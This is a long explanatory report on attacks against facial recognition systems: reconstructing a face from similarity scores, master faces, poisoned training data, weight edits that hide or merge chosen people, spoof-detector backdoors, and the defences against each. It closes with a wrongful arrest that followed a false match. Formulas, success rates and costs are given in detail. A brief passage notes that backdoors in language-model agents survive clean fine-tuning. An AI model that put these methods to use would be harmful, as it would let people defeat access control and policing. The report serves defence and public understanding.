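The researchers took pairs of photographs of the same person from three public test sets and enrolled the first photograph of each pair. The test sets were LFW, a standard collection of faces from the web; CFP-FP, which pairs frontal views with profiles; and AgeDB, which pairs photographs taken at different ages. The researchers allowed 100 score queries per enrolled photograph.

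| Test set | 2024 method, threshold 80 | 2024 method, threshold 99 | 2026 method, threshold 80 | 2026 method, threshold 99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | 21.1% | 0.33% | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| CFP-FP | 14.9% | 0.14% | 99.9% | 95.2% |
| AgeDB | 15.5% | 0.17% | 100% | 96.9% |

The figure of 100 queries excludes the 4,950 comparisons between pairs of reference faces. An attacker makes these comparisons once, through their own account, and can reuse the results for every target. Each further target costs about ten cents in fees.

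At thresholds of 80 and 90, about 60 queries were enough for nearly every target. At a threshold of 99, the success rate stayed low until about 50 queries, then rose sharply.

The attack succeeded on the LFW dataset between 32.63% and 89.27% of the time against three open models that the attacker did not have, with the threshold set for a false match rate of one in a million. The most resistant model differed from the attacker's stand-in model in architecture, training data and training method. At a false match rate of one in 100,000, the attack succeeded against that same model over 99% of the time.

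The gap between those two results may come partly from how the researchers estimated the stricter threshold. The model's threshold rises from 0.30 to 0.52 between the two settings. They estimated the higher value from samples of 4,096 people, or about 8.4 million pairs, so it depends on roughly the eight highest-scoring pairs in each sample. A few people filed under two names would be enough to raise it. If that happened, the true one-in-a-million threshold is lower and the attack would succeed more than 32.63% of the time.

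A threshold this strict also rejects genuine users. The open models rejected between 40% and 47% of genuine pairs on CFP-FP and between 41% and 68% on AgeDB. They often accepted attack pictures at a higher rate than genuine ones. One model accepted 60% of genuine CFP-FP pairs and 93% of the attack pictures. The comparison favours the attacker, whose picture is built to match the exact photograph on file, while the genuine person offers a different photograph with a new pose. The same is true at a door, though, because employees never look exactly as they did at enrolment.

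### What the threshold of 99 protects against

Amazon settled on a 99% threshold in response to accidental errors. After the ACLU tested Amazon's system on members of Congress in 2018, a spokesperson told reporters that the company guided police to use at least 95%, but the company gave the figure as 99% in a blog post the same day, according to *About Face* by the US watchdog group POGO. Amazon also reran the test at 99% with a set of faces 30 times larger and found no misidentifications, according to Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018).

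That result is compatible with the 92.8%. Amazon compared photographs of strangers, whose embeddings are rarely very close together, while Kim and colleagues made a picture to match one particular embedding. An FMR covers only comparisons between strangers. With a higher threshold, the attacker needs a more accurate picture. This stopped the 2024 method, but better methods overcame it two years later.

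The distinction matters most where no person checks the result. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists an employee badge combined with a 99% face match among the uses that do not require human review. It recommends that people review matches in police work, where they would have a good chance of noticing the attack because the generated faces barely resemble their targets. This is true even when Rekognition scores a generated face higher than a second real photograph of the target.

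Kim and colleagues sent their pictures to Rekognition as files, with no camera or liveness check, and did not attack any organisation's working system. Rekognition's face detector accepted every picture, but liveness checking is a separate Amazon service, and customers set its threshold, according to AWS's *Amazon Rekognition Face Liveness*. An attacker at a door would have to print or display the picture and get it past spoof detection. An attacker who can bypass the camera and inject images directly is in nearly the same position as the researchers.

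The attacker also needs scores against the enrolled face, which buying a Rekognition account does not provide. Someone outside a door that only opens or stays shut sees no score. The most likely sources are an app that passes the score on to its users and an insider at the company that runs the system. A single score, such as one quoted in a warrant application, reveals almost nothing about a face. If the target's photographs are already online, an attacker could use one of those instead.

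### Master faces

A different attack needs no scores from the target system and no particular victim. A master face is a picture made to match as many people as possible, much as a master key opens many locks. For a collection of enrolled faces, the attacker looks for the picture x that maximises

number of people v for whom cos(f(x), f(v)) > t

where f is the model and t the threshold. The idea depends on crowding. If many people's embeddings lie close together in one region, a picture in the middle of that region can match a lot of them. Nguyen, Marcel and colleagues (2021), in *Master Face Attacks on Face Recognition Systems*, suggested this explanation, and found that master faces mostly kept their effect in a simulation of showing them to a camera.

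In *Generating Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks with a Network-Assisted Latent Space Evolution* (2021), Shmelkin, Friedlander and Wolf searched a face generator's outputs and found single pictures that matched more than 20% of the people in LFW. Nine pictures together matched 40% to 60%, at an FMR of about one in 1,000, but the researchers had optimised those nine on the same people they then counted. In a 2022 extension, *Generating 2D and 3D Master Faces for Dictionary Attacks*, the group reported a three-dimensional master face that matched over 32% of another collection.

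*On the (Limited) Generalization of MasterFace Attacks* (Terhörst, Bierbaum and colleagues, 2022) tested the published pictures on six newer models. At a false match rate of one in 1,000, where an ordinary stranger's face should match about 0.1% of people, each picture matched between 0.01% and 0.31%. The earlier work had reported 17% to 22% for people left out of the search. Newer models also separate people better, which leaves fewer crowded regions to exploit.

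The published master faces therefore did about as well as ordinary strangers' faces on models they were not made for. The follow-up left open whether an attacker who could study a modern model could make a better master face for it. Paik and colleagues found that an attacker can study the model by becoming a customer of the same service the target uses. Suppliers advertise their customers, and privacy rules often require an organisation to disclose who handles its face data, so the attacker can frequently learn which service a system uses.

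The attacker has the service compare many pictures they chose and arranges the scores in a table, S. If the columns of A are the secret embeddings of those pictures, then S = AᵀA, because each score is the dot product of two embeddings. The attacker can then use standard algebra to find a matrix L with LᵀL = S, and L is always a rotated copy of A. L is like a map drawn from the distances between towns, which may be turned the wrong way round but still shows where the towns are crowded together.

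The researchers mapped 93,431 people and had a program choose the 5, 10 or 30 points with the most people around them. They then used the 2024 score-based method to generate a face at each point. For Rekognition, this cost about $100 in one-time fees. The target system receives only those 5, 10 or 30 pictures and returns yes or no.

Their headline figure, an improvement of up to 9.5 times, comes from five attempts on an open model at an FMR of one in 100,000. The chance of success rose from 0.008% to 0.076%, or about one in 1,300. LFW has 13,233 pictures, so 0.076% is at most ten of them, and ten attempts scored lower than five, at 0.049%. The multiplier is therefore very uncertain. The researchers also reported the settings of their method that worked best. The results on Rekognition, again for LFW, were more modest:

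| Attempts | FMR 1 in 10,000: ordinary faces | FMR 1 in 10,000: master faces | FMR 1 in 100,000: ordinary faces | FMR 1 in 100,000: master faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.049% | 0.143% | 0.007% | 0.046% |
| 10 | 0.098% | 0.199% | 0.014% | 0.059% |
| 30 | 0.294% | 0.817% | 0.041% | 0.114% |

Much of the gain came from access to Rekognition's scores. At the laxer setting, thirty master faces made on an open model alone succeeded 0.468% of the time, compared with 0.817% for those made with the scores.

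Against one enrolled person, an attacker who makes thirty attempts still fails more than 99% of the time. A door that searches a gallery is much more vulnerable. The formula for a search, 1 − (1 − FMR)^N, still applies with the table's rates in place of the FMR. With 1,000 employees and an FMR of one in 100,000, five ordinary faces have about a 7% chance of opening the door, and five master faces about 37%. This assumes that the employees resemble the people in LFW and that their risks are independent.

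The tests provide little evidence about stricter settings. The confidence thresholds for the three false match rates tested on Rekognition were 22.9, 45.0 and 68.7, all below the default of 80 and far below 99. Paik and colleagues also submitted digital files and included no liveness check. Their master faces for Rekognition matched women and people of other races but look like white men, so a guard would probably stop most people who tried to use one.

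### Hiding scores, limiting attempts and spotting attacks

The simplest defence against reconstruction is to stop returning scores. But deployers use scores to choose a threshold and investigate errors, and reviewers use them to rank candidates. Kim and colleagues add that insiders would still see the raw values. In *Template recovery attack on encrypted face recognition systems with unprotected decision*, Bassit and colleagues (2025) studied such an insider, a service provider that follows the rules and legitimately receives scores for encrypted faces. With a model similar to the system's own, it needed 50 to 192 scores to recover an embedding. The damage is hard to undo, because a new photograph of the same person gives an embedding close to the old one, so the recovered embedding would probably still match.

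Yes-or-no answers also leak information, though far more slowly. Rahimi and colleagues first tried faces until one was accepted by chance. From that embedding they moved outwards in random directions, and used repeated yes-or-no answers to find where acceptance stopped. All such boundary points are equally far from the hidden embedding, so 513 of them determine where it is. The expected number of attempts is

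1/FMR + 20 × 513

or 11,260 at an FMR of one in 1,000. A strict threshold helps here, because at one in a million the first step alone takes about a million attempts. The attacker must also be able to submit embeddings directly, for example by controlling the sensor, which rules out someone standing at an ordinary door. Master faces are unaffected by hidden scores, since they never use the target's scores in the first place.

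Limiting attempts works against all of these attacks, but the system has to count attempts against each enrolled person, because a limit on each account or device does little if the attacker can use several. A limit that resets is weaker still, because, as Bassit and colleagues point out, an attacker can send queries in batches and wait. At five attempts a day, 100 scores take 20 days, while 11,260 yes-or-no answers take about six years. Hiding scores and setting a daily limit are therefore much stronger together than either is alone. A lifetime limit would be safer, but somebody who uses a door every morning would soon reach it. Counting only failed attempts avoids this, but it could lock out people whom the system recognises poorly, and anyone could lock out a colleague by failing on purpose in their name.

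Providers now find it harder to detect attacks from query patterns. In a trial-and-error attack, each picture is a slight variation on the last, so providers can recognise and filter the sequence. The 100 reference faces are unrelated to one another and do not depend on earlier answers, so an attacker can spread them over weeks or mix them with ordinary traffic. A provider could check whether the same faces are being compared with many different people, but it would have to keep a record of customers' query pictures, which are sensitive.

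Paik and colleagues suggest adding random noise to the scores, which would distort the attacker's map, but they did not test this. Noise also makes the scores less useful to honest customers. If the service adds new noise to each response, an attacker can average it out by repeating the query.

Changing the model may offer more protection. Kim and colleagues attacked a model trained to spread faces more evenly, and succeeded 41% of the time at an FMR of one in a million, compared with 85% to 89% for comparable models. The success rate was 0.13% against a model built along lines proposed in *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025), whose arrangement of faces differs more from that of open models. The attacker used the same stand-in model in every test, so a better-suited one might restore some of the attack's success. Only the developer can change the model, and every deployer would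 then have to enrol its people again, because embeddings from the old model cannot be compared with those from the new one.

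## Models altered to misrecognise chosen people

An attacker who can alter a facial recognition model can choose in advance whom it will fail to recognise, or which two people it will confuse, while its results for everyone else stay almost the same. This puts them in a stronger position than attackers who wear printed glasses or build a face from similarity scores, who cannot change the model.

An attacker can plant such a backdoor through data poisoning, which means adding altered or mislabelled pictures to the training data. Poisoned data usually train the model to respond to a trigger, such as a particular pair of glasses or style of make-up, which someone later wears in front of the camera. The attacker can also edit the model's weights after training, which requires no access to the training data. This method can work without a trigger, so that the model errs on ordinary pictures of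 the chosen person. Many defences search for triggers and therefore cannot detect a backdoor without one.

### Sunglasses, smiles and make-up

According to *Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* (Raj, Pal and Arora, 2025), Xinyun Chen and colleagues trained a model in 2017 to label anyone wearing a particular pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. They could pick any pair because they taught the model to respond to it, whereas the printed glasses of 2016 needed a pattern calculated to fool a model that was already trained.

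A border officer can ask a traveller to take off glasses. Sarkar, Benkraouda and Maniatakos (2020), in *FaceHack*, instead used facial expressions as triggers, including a natural smile, arched eyebrows and a slightly open mouth. For online profile pictures, they used a popular photo app's filters, which make a face look older or younger or add make-up. *MakeupAttack* (2024) also used make-up styles as the trigger.

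Inconspicuous triggers have drawbacks for the attacker. If the trigger is a smile, other people may set off the backdoor by accident. Raj and colleagues trained networks to respond to one accessory, such as a red hat, and found that different accessories sometimes triggered the backdoor too. It is also hard to train a network to respond to a small trigger. *Model Pairing Using Embedding Translation for Backdoor Attack Detection* (Unnervik, Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues, 2024) reports that a large checkerboard pattern let the impostor pass as the victim 98.7% of the time on average. A small square worked 39% of the time, and its success rate varied widely from one trained model to the next.

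### Poisoned data in a complete system

Most of the early experiments attacked models that pick a name from a fixed list. Door and police systems instead compare the embeddings of people who were not in the training data, so an attacker cannot simply train them to identify anyone in sunglasses as a certain employee. Le Roux, Teglia and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, got round this by adding a trigger to random training pictures and relabelling all of them as one person. Training moves the embeddings of pictures with the same label closer together, so the model learned to place anyone wearing the trigger in one region of its embedding space. An insider helping the attacker then enrols at the door wearing the trigger, and anyone else who later wears it matches the insider.

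With 5% of the training pictures poisoned, the attack succeeded at or close to 100% of the time on recognition models of five designs, without reducing their accuracy on ordinary faces. In a collection of ten million pictures, that would still mean poisoning half a million. The researchers also tried to do without the insider by training models to match a face with the trigger to many enrolled people at once, but this worked at most 15.2% of the time.

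A real system also has to detect the face and accept it as live. Le Roux and colleagues therefore multiplied three rates:

attacks that survive = (faces detected) × (detected faces accepted as live) × (pairs of accepted faces that match)

In one of the 20 test systems, the spoof detector stopped about 80% of the pictures that carried a small patch. A faint wave pattern over the whole face was more successful, but at most 71.3% of those attacks passed every stage of the system. A backdoor that works nearly perfectly in the recognition model alone can therefore be much less effective in a finished product.

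Altering one of the other models worked better. Up to 82.5% of attacks survived with the backdoor in the spoof detector, and up to 93.4% with a backdoor that made the face detector misplace the eyes and mouth. The misplaced landmarks led the software to crop and rotate the face wrongly. The later models had not been trained on such faces, and tended to accept them as live and give them similar embeddings. A buyer who examines only the recognition model would therefore miss an effective attack in a component that may come from a different supplier.

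For these measurements the researchers added the triggers to image files, and a faint wave pattern across the whole face would be hard to wear in person. They also found that an insider could get results comparable to the patch backdoors with an unaltered model by enrolling in a mask with a calculated pattern, although the mask is larger and easier to notice. An attacker who already has an insider willing to do this gains less from poisoning the training data.

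### Teaching a spoof detector to accept one fake

Spoof detectors learn from pictures labelled "live" or "spoof", which makes them vulnerable to poisoning as well. Le Roux and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training pictures by putting a trigger patch on fakes and labelling them live. Their two detectors accepted 99.9% to 100% of fakes with the patch and remained about as accurate as before on everything else. But anyone who looked through the training data could have noticed the patches and the wrong labels.

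In *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods*, Iwamatsu, Ito and Aoki (2025) tried to make poisoned training images harder to notice. They chose one fake, a face shown on a screen, and embedded its features in pictures of live people. The pictures looked almost unchanged and their labels stayed correct. A detector trained on them could learn to treat that fake as live.

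The table gives the results for this method. The error rate is the average of the APCER and BPCER, the two spoof detection errors.

| Detector and test data | Live training pictures replaced | Error rate before | Error rate after | Chosen fake accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STDN, SiW data | 50% | 12.68% | 19.06% | 100% |
| PatchNet, SiW data | 60% | 2.56% | 1.98% | 100% |
| PatchNet, OULU-NPU data | 80% | 8.37% | 8.00% | 43.33% |

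The error rate in the STDN test rose by half, which a careful buyer might notice, although Iwamatsu and colleagues describe it as almost unchanged. The PatchNet result on SiW is more worrying because the detector became slightly more accurate overall. In another test condition, the attack on STDN worked only when the detector's accuracy also fell. The main obstacle for an attacker is having to replace half of the live pictures in the training set. Someone who can do that largely controls the set, so the attack suits a dishonest data supplier or an employee of the developer.

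### Hiding a person by deleting one direction

*Facial Misrecognition Systems* (Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir, 2023) assumes an attacker who downloads a public face model, edits only its last layer and uploads the result as an improved version. This requires no poisoned data, trigger or further training. The attacker needs some photographs of the people they want to target, but does not have to know the buyer's gallery or threshold.

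In many face models the last layer is a matrix of weights, W, which produces the embedding. The attacker replaces it with

W_new = (I − x xᵀ) W

Here x is a vector of length 1 that gives a direction in the space of embeddings, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged. Multiplying by I − x xᵀ removes only the part of each embedding that lies along x. The new matrix is the same size as the old one, so the design of the model does not change.

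To hide a person, the attacker sets x to the average direction of that person's embeddings. Photographs of the same person score as highly similar because their embeddings share this direction. Pose, lighting and similar factors add small differences that point in a different direction for each photograph. Suppose two photographs have the embeddings (0.98, 0.2, 0) and (0.98, 0, 0.2), which have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Deleting the first direction leaves (0, 0.2, 0) and (0, 0, 0.2), whose similarity is 0. These vectors are short, but cosine similarity ignores length, so the system treats the photographs as showing different people.

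Altering a model to misrecognise someone could prevent a watchlist match, or stop police from linking sightings of that person by different street cameras. It might also defeat a search without a threshold, because the person's own mugshot should score about as low as a stranger's. Face paint may not defeat such a search.

### Merging two people

To make the model confuse two people, the attacker deletes the direction of the difference between them. Suppose their average embeddings are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are perpendicular and have a similarity of 0. The difference is (1, −1, 0). Each embedding consists of the midpoint, (½, ½, 0), plus or minus half of that difference, so deleting the difference has this effect:

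(1, 0, 0) → (½, ½, 0)

(0, 1, 0) → (½, ½, 0)

(0, 0, 1) → (0, 0, 1)

The first two people now have the same embedding and a similarity of 1, so each could use the other's passport. A third person's embedding at (0, 0, 1) has no component along the difference between the first two people's original embeddings, so it doesn't change, and its similarity to both of the others is still 0.

Real photographs are scattered around these averages. The deletion shortens both people's embeddings by a factor of √2 but leaves the scatter as it was, so the angles between photographs grow. For two photographs of the same person, roughly,

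1 − cos(after) = 2 × (1 − cos(before))

A pair that scored 0.7 would then score 0.4 and might miss the threshold. Zehavi and colleagues corrected this by stretching the embeddings along the merged direction by a factor of about √2, which restores their original length. Stretching further would make the attack succeed more often, but would also distort other people's embeddings more.

Deleting the direction also changes other people's embeddings, but it has little effect on how well the model recognises them. On average, an embedding of 512 numbers has only 1/512 of its squared length along any one direction unrelated to that person. Each further backdoor deletes another direction, so the damage would build up if an attacker hid a great many people in one model.

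### Results on FaceNet

The researchers tested two versions of FaceNet, each trained on a different collection of photographs. They measured accuracy for other people on LFW and SLLFW, a harder version that pairs different people who look alike. Success is the share of photograph pairs for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted, across 100 attacks on randomly chosen targets.

| Training data and test set | Accuracy before | Accuracy after hiding | Hiding succeeded | Accuracy after merging | Merging succeeded |
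|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGFace2, LFW | 99.35% | 99.32% | 97.41% | 99.30% | 94.82% |
| CASIA-WebFace, LFW | 98.30% | 98.33% | 97.67% | 98.33% | 89.73% |
| VGGFace2, SLLFW | 94.85% | 94.69% | 99.48% | 94.66% | 77.48% |
| CASIA-WebFace, SLLFW | 92.75% | 92.68% | 99.53% | 92.74% | 67.52% |

When Zehavi and colleagues hid ten celebrities one at a time, the model failed to match two pictures of the same celebrity between 97.02% and 98.31% of the time. They also merged pairs of people who look nothing alike. The model matched pictures of Morgan Freeman with pictures of Scarlett Johansson 98.47% of the time, and the results for three other pairs were within 0.4 percentage points of that. Accuracy for everyone else mostly fell by less than 0.05%.

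Backdoors barely interfered with each other. With all ten celebrities hidden in one model, the success rate for each fell by at most 1.01 percentage points, and overall accuracy fell from 99.35% to 98.87%. Several attackers could therefore alter the same public model one after another without knowing about each other. Dumford and Scheirer had earlier tried editing weights directly, searching for suitable changes by trial, in *Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations* (2018). Zehavi and colleagues put that method's average success rate at about 37%, compared with 94.82% for merging in the most similar setting.

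The merging results are less certain than the hiding results. SLLFW requires a stricter threshold because it pairs different people who look alike, and merging succeeded much less often there. The thresholds in all of these tests were probably far laxer than one giving an FMR of one in a million, since even the unaltered model got at least 0.65% of pairs wrong. At a stricter threshold, merging would probably work less often and hiding even more often. The algebra applies to any model whose last layer is linear, but FaceNet dates from 2015, and the success rates may not carry over to newer models that group each person's photographs more tightly.

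### Why acceptance tests miss the change

Buyers usually judge a model by its accuracy on a benchmark. Sarkar and colleagues point out that an altered model will still perform as expected when a buyer tests it on pictures the supplier has never seen. The alteration doesn't show because none of the test pictures contains the trigger. A benchmark is also unlikely to reveal a backdoor that has no trigger, because it almost certainly doesn't include the targeted people.

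Including the targets in the test set would hardly help, because an accuracy figure is an average. A test set of 1,000 people contains 499,500 different pairs, and a merger affects one of them. Even if the two merged people matched each other every time, the measured FMR would rise by only about two in a million. Hiding one person in 1,000 would add about 0.1 percentage points to the FNMR if everyone had the same number of photographs. A buyer would probably attribute such small changes to the choice of test pictures.

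A good score in NIST's tests does not rule out tampering either. NIST examines the copy that the developer submits, and somebody could alter another copy later, while building it into a product or installing it.

Deployers would learn more by testing the model on the people on their own lists. A building operator or police force could take several photographs of each person on its list and check that each person's photographs match each other and nobody else's. This should reveal whether the model has been altered to miss someone on the list. The test would reveal that the model treats two people as the same person only if both were on the list, and one of them may be a stranger whose photograph the deployer has never had. It would also miss an alteration triggered by something a person wears, unless somebody happened to be wearing it in the photographs.

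### Defences that look for a trigger

Raj and colleagues tried to work out which accessory sets off a backdoor. Their software first calculates a pattern that, when added to any face, makes the model name a particular person. It then searches a collection of hats, sunglasses, masks and similar items for those that best resemble the pattern. In tests on 50 altered networks, the right kind and colour of accessory was among the top five suggestions 74% of the time. A brute-force search, which pastes every item onto faces at many positions and sizes, achieved 56%. When the trigger was a combination of two objects, the success rate fell to 20% for their method and zero for brute force.

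Deciding whether a network had a backdoor at all was harder. On ten altered and ten clean networks, the method had a reported detection rate of 94% but also flagged half of the clean ones. The researchers suggest that these false alarms may reflect real weaknesses that nobody had planted. At that rate, a buyer would still have to reject or further investigate half of all clean models.

Wahida, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2025), in *From Detection to Correction*, examined the pictures instead of the model. They asked five commercial AI models that can interpret images, including versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, to look for stickers, odd make-up or other signs of tampering. They counted a picture as poisoned if at least three of the five models flagged it. This method caught every poisoned picture in three sets of 100 and wrongly flagged between 1% and 6% of the clean ones. Only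 two of the sets showed faces, and together those contained 27 poisoned pictures, so the perfect detection rate for faces is based on a small sample.

The second half of the method corrects flagged pictures by adding calculated noise, and it succeeded every time. The calculation adjusts the picture until a clean model assigns it to the right person, so it needs that person's identity as an input. The picture's label provides this during training, but at a door the system is still trying to establish who the visitor is. The method also allowed each pixel in the face pictures to change by more than half of the full brightness range, which is probably enough to make a picture match almost anyone. The 100% correction rate is therefore poor evidence that the method would protect an entrance.

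### Checks on the embeddings and weights

Unnervik and colleagues ran two models side by side to detect backdoors. Different models produce different embeddings, so they used part of a collection of about 70,000 unlabelled faces to learn a linear translation from one model's embeddings to the other's. If the translated embedding of a new picture does not match the second model's own, the system raises an alarm. The method can work even if both models have backdoors, as long as the backdoors are different.

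The system caught more of the pictures with a trigger when the operator accepted more false alarms. When it rejected 1% of genuine pictures, it missed about 22% of the pictures with a trigger on average, and nearly half in the worst combination of models. With a 5% rejection rate, it missed at most 13%. With a 0.1% rate, it missed more than half in five of the ten combinations. In an office with 1,000 entries a day, the 5% setting would cause about 50 false alarms a day.

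The comparison does not assume a trigger, so it might also detect a hidden or merged person, but the researchers tested only triggers. It may miss the alteration if the altered model is the one being translated into. Deleting a direction and translating are both linear operations, so the translation may learn to delete the same direction, and the two embeddings would then agree. Translating from the altered model instead should avoid this, because no translation can restore what that model has deleted.

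Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, looked for backdoors in a model's weights. They trained 30 clean copies of FaceNet and used 18 of them to learn how the weights of its last layer normally vary. They then scored the other 12 clean copies and 22 copies with trigger-based backdoors. The scores separated the two groups perfectly, but the method requires the clean training data and enough computing power to train many copies, which few buyers have.

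Zehavi and colleagues proposed a check for their own attack that needs less computation. FaceNet's last layer can normally produce embeddings in 512 independent directions, a number called its rank. Each backdoor reduces the rank by one, which anyone with the weights can calculate in moments. They then showed how to evade this check. The layer has 1,792 inputs and only 512 outputs, so it ignores many combinations of inputs. An attacker can use one of these combinations to fill the missing direction, which restores the full rank without restoring the information about the target.

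A buyer who has the original public model could check for this kind of attack by comparing its last layer with that of the purchased model. After an attack, the difference between the layers has a rank of only one or a few, whereas ordinary fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) would usually change the layer in many directions. This conclusion comes from the algebra, not from a test, and an attacker could hide the traces by also doing some ordinary fine-tuning.

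| Check | Does it assume a trigger? | Could it find a trigger-free weight change? |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the accessory (Raj and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Inspecting and correcting pictures (Wahida and colleagues) | Yes, one visible in the picture | No, because the pictures are genuine |
| Comparing two models (Unnervik and colleagues) | No, but tested only on triggers | Possibly, depending on the direction of translation |
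| Comparing weights with clean copies (Unnervik and Marcel) | No, but tested only on triggers | Possibly |
| Calculating the rank (Zehavi and colleagues) | No | Yes, unless the attacker disguises it |

Customers who use facial recognition through an online service cannot inspect the model's weights and often cannot compare embeddings. They can still test the service on the people they need it to identify correctly.

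### How an altered model could reach a buyer

Training a good face model takes many photographs and a lot of computing power, so small companies have a strong incentive to start from a free one. An integrator may download a public model, fine-tune it and sell it inside a door terminal. The building operator sees only the terminal's brand and may not know where the model came from. This also makes it harder to determine who is responsible for any harm.

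Developers seem to check such models very little. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied 16,977 models that a security database had flagged as unsafe on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models of all kinds. They found 3,757 of these models, or 22%, in the code of at least one public project, and traced 419 further models fine-tuned from them. None of the recurring code patterns they analysed included a step to verify where a model came from. The database mostly covers files that run hostile code when opened. It also covers backdoors built into a network's design, but a face model with an altered last layer could still pass its scans.

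*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) notes that a safer file format prevents a model file from running hostile code but does not prevent malicious behaviour by the model itself. Digital signatures can show that a file has not changed since the publisher signed it, but few developers use them, and sharing sites have no common standard for checking a model's integrity. Signatures also would not help if the publisher were the attacker.

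Fine-tuning by the buyer may not remove a backdoor. In tests on language-model agents, *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that backdoors in the original model still worked more than 90% of the time after training on thousands of clean examples. Face models may behave differently. The attack by Zehavi and colleagues changes only the last layer, so a buyer who discarded that layer and trained a new one would probably remove the backdoor. Further training of the altered layer might not remove it.

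*Rethinking the Vulnerabilities of Face Recognition Systems* (2024) calls attacks that require changing the training data "far from feasible", because outsiders usually do not know which system they face and cannot alter its data. The paper favours a rival attack at enrolment, but its objection is sound for large developers that train their own models. It is weaker for products based on public models, where the attacker only needs to persuade somebody to use an altered copy. Even then, an attacker who uploads a model cannot control which buildings or agencies use it. Someone with a particular target would do better as an employee or contractor of the developer or integrator, with access to replace a file.

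Attackers already use model-sharing sites. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) describes four real samples of malicious software that its research team found in shared models and reported to Hugging Face. Those attacks used hostile code, and nobody has publicly identified a deployed face recognition system whose training data or weights an attacker had altered to misrecognise people. Unnervik and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, without thorough detection methods, people could only speculate whether such attacks had happened. A system altered to hide a person or merge two people would record what looked like an ordinary false non-match or false match, so an operator who did not suspect the model would have little reason to investigate.

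## What a false match does in a police investigation

Nobody has publicly traced a wrongful arrest to a deliberate attack on facial recognition. In the known American cases, lawyers and reporters have blamed ordinary software errors and officers who failed to check the results. In one case, according to ACLU of Maryland (2026), someone posed as several bank customers in 2019 and 2020 and withdrew thousands of dollars. Face recognition software then suggested Kimberlee Williams, who was innocent, as the impostor. The thief had deceived bank staff, but nothing on record suggests an attempt to fool the software.

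These arrests still matter for security because police handle a false match the same way whatever caused it, and they may never learn the cause. Lawyers for Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police wrongly accused of trying to lure a child, say the department responsible never investigated how the mistake happened.

### From a photograph of a screen to an arrest

Dillon's case is unusually well documented. Most of the details come from the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which his lawyers filed in federal court in July. It gives his side of a dispute that no court has yet decided, but it quotes police notes and dates each step.

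On the night of 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach repeatedly asked a girl under twelve to leave with him. The next morning, an officer watched the restaurant's surveillance footage and photographed the computer screen twice with his phone. The photos showed the man's face at low resolution, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Dillon's lawyers believe that police later used these photos in a facial recognition search, even though the investigator, Scott O'Connell, had the footage itself. Photographing a screen loses detail and adds glare and colour distortion, and the image was already poor.

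The restaurant manager told O'Connell that she had seen the man several times and called him a regular customer. O'Connell looked through booking photographs and the county's sex offender register without finding him, then sent a bulletin to neighbouring agencies. James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, ran the pictures through a face recognition program and emailed the result on 15 December. O'Connell noted "a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crab fisherman in Fort Myers, more than 300 miles away.

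Such a score is not a probability, and it would have been more useful alongside the other candidates' scores. A candidate at 93% stands out if the next one is at 60%, but not if ten others are at 92%. Dillon's lawyers have found no sign that O'Connell asked how many candidates the search had returned, what they had scored or which algorithm it had used.

O'Connell phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and that he had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. As Dillon remembers it, O'Connell replied that he was looking at the mugshot and the footage and was convinced. Dillon then called his local police and the Jacksonville Beach police to ask about it. Both told him it sounded like a hoax or a scam.

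In January, another officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, and she picked Dillon's. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure". Nobody showed the girl any photographs. Two days later, an analyst reported that the county's licence plate readers had recorded neither of Dillon's vehicles on the day of the incident, the day before or the day after. The case file has no entries for the next six months. On 31 July 2024, O'Connell applied for an arrest warrant, and a judge signed it the next day.

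The suit turns largely on the difference between that application and what O'Connell already knew:

| Subject | What the application contained | What it left out, according to the suit |
|---|---|---|
| Face search | A "93% match" | The poor quality of the picture, and the department's own rule that results are only leads |
| The witness | A description of the suspect "similar" to the victim's | The manager was busy and did not see or hear the whole encounter |
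| The line-up | A "sequential" procedure | The officer also showed her all six photographs at once |
| The suspect's habits | Nothing | He was a regular customer, and Dillon lived over 300 miles away |
| Dillon's vehicles | Nothing | Plate readers had not recorded them |
| Dillon's answer | Nothing | He denied it and described his scar |

Some of the omitted facts are stronger evidence than others. The plate-reader evidence is weaker because the readers cover only some roads and a visitor can arrive in somebody else's car. The suspect's regular visits are much harder to reconcile with Dillon's guilt, and O'Connell could have seen that without further inquiry. He could also have searched the restaurant's records for the real culprit. The suspect collected food without ordering at the counter, so Dillon's lawyers think he ordered through an app, which would normally require a payment method,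 a phone number or an email address.

A sheriff's deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August 2024, in front of his wife. When the couple protested that he had never been there, the deputy replied that the investigation was "all Jacksonville". Dillon spent the night in custody, then paid $1,500 and pledged the title to his truck to get out. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October, 59 days after the arrest (the complaint gives 69, which doesn't match its own dates). By then he had lost about a month's work, and it took him nearly a year to clear the arrest from his record. He sued on 10 June 2026.

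Dillon's photograph is probably still in the gallery. According to the suit, a deputy in his home county had also named him as a suspect in an April 2023 bar fight after a face search. His lawyers believe he cannot have the photograph removed, which would mean that each new search compares it with another person's face.

### Why the line-up repeated the error

The warrant application presented the face search and the manager's choice as two pieces of evidence pointing to the same man, when they were closer to one piece counted twice.

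A photo line-up, which American police call an array, shows a witness the suspect's photo among photos of "fillers", people known to be innocent. It tests a suspicion well when police had a reason other than appearance to suspect the person. Suppose police suspect a man because they found his fingerprints on a stolen car. If he is innocent, he has no particular reason to look like the thief, and a witness who doesn't recognise anybody is unlikely to choose him over five fillers. If the witness does choose him, the police have new evidence against him.

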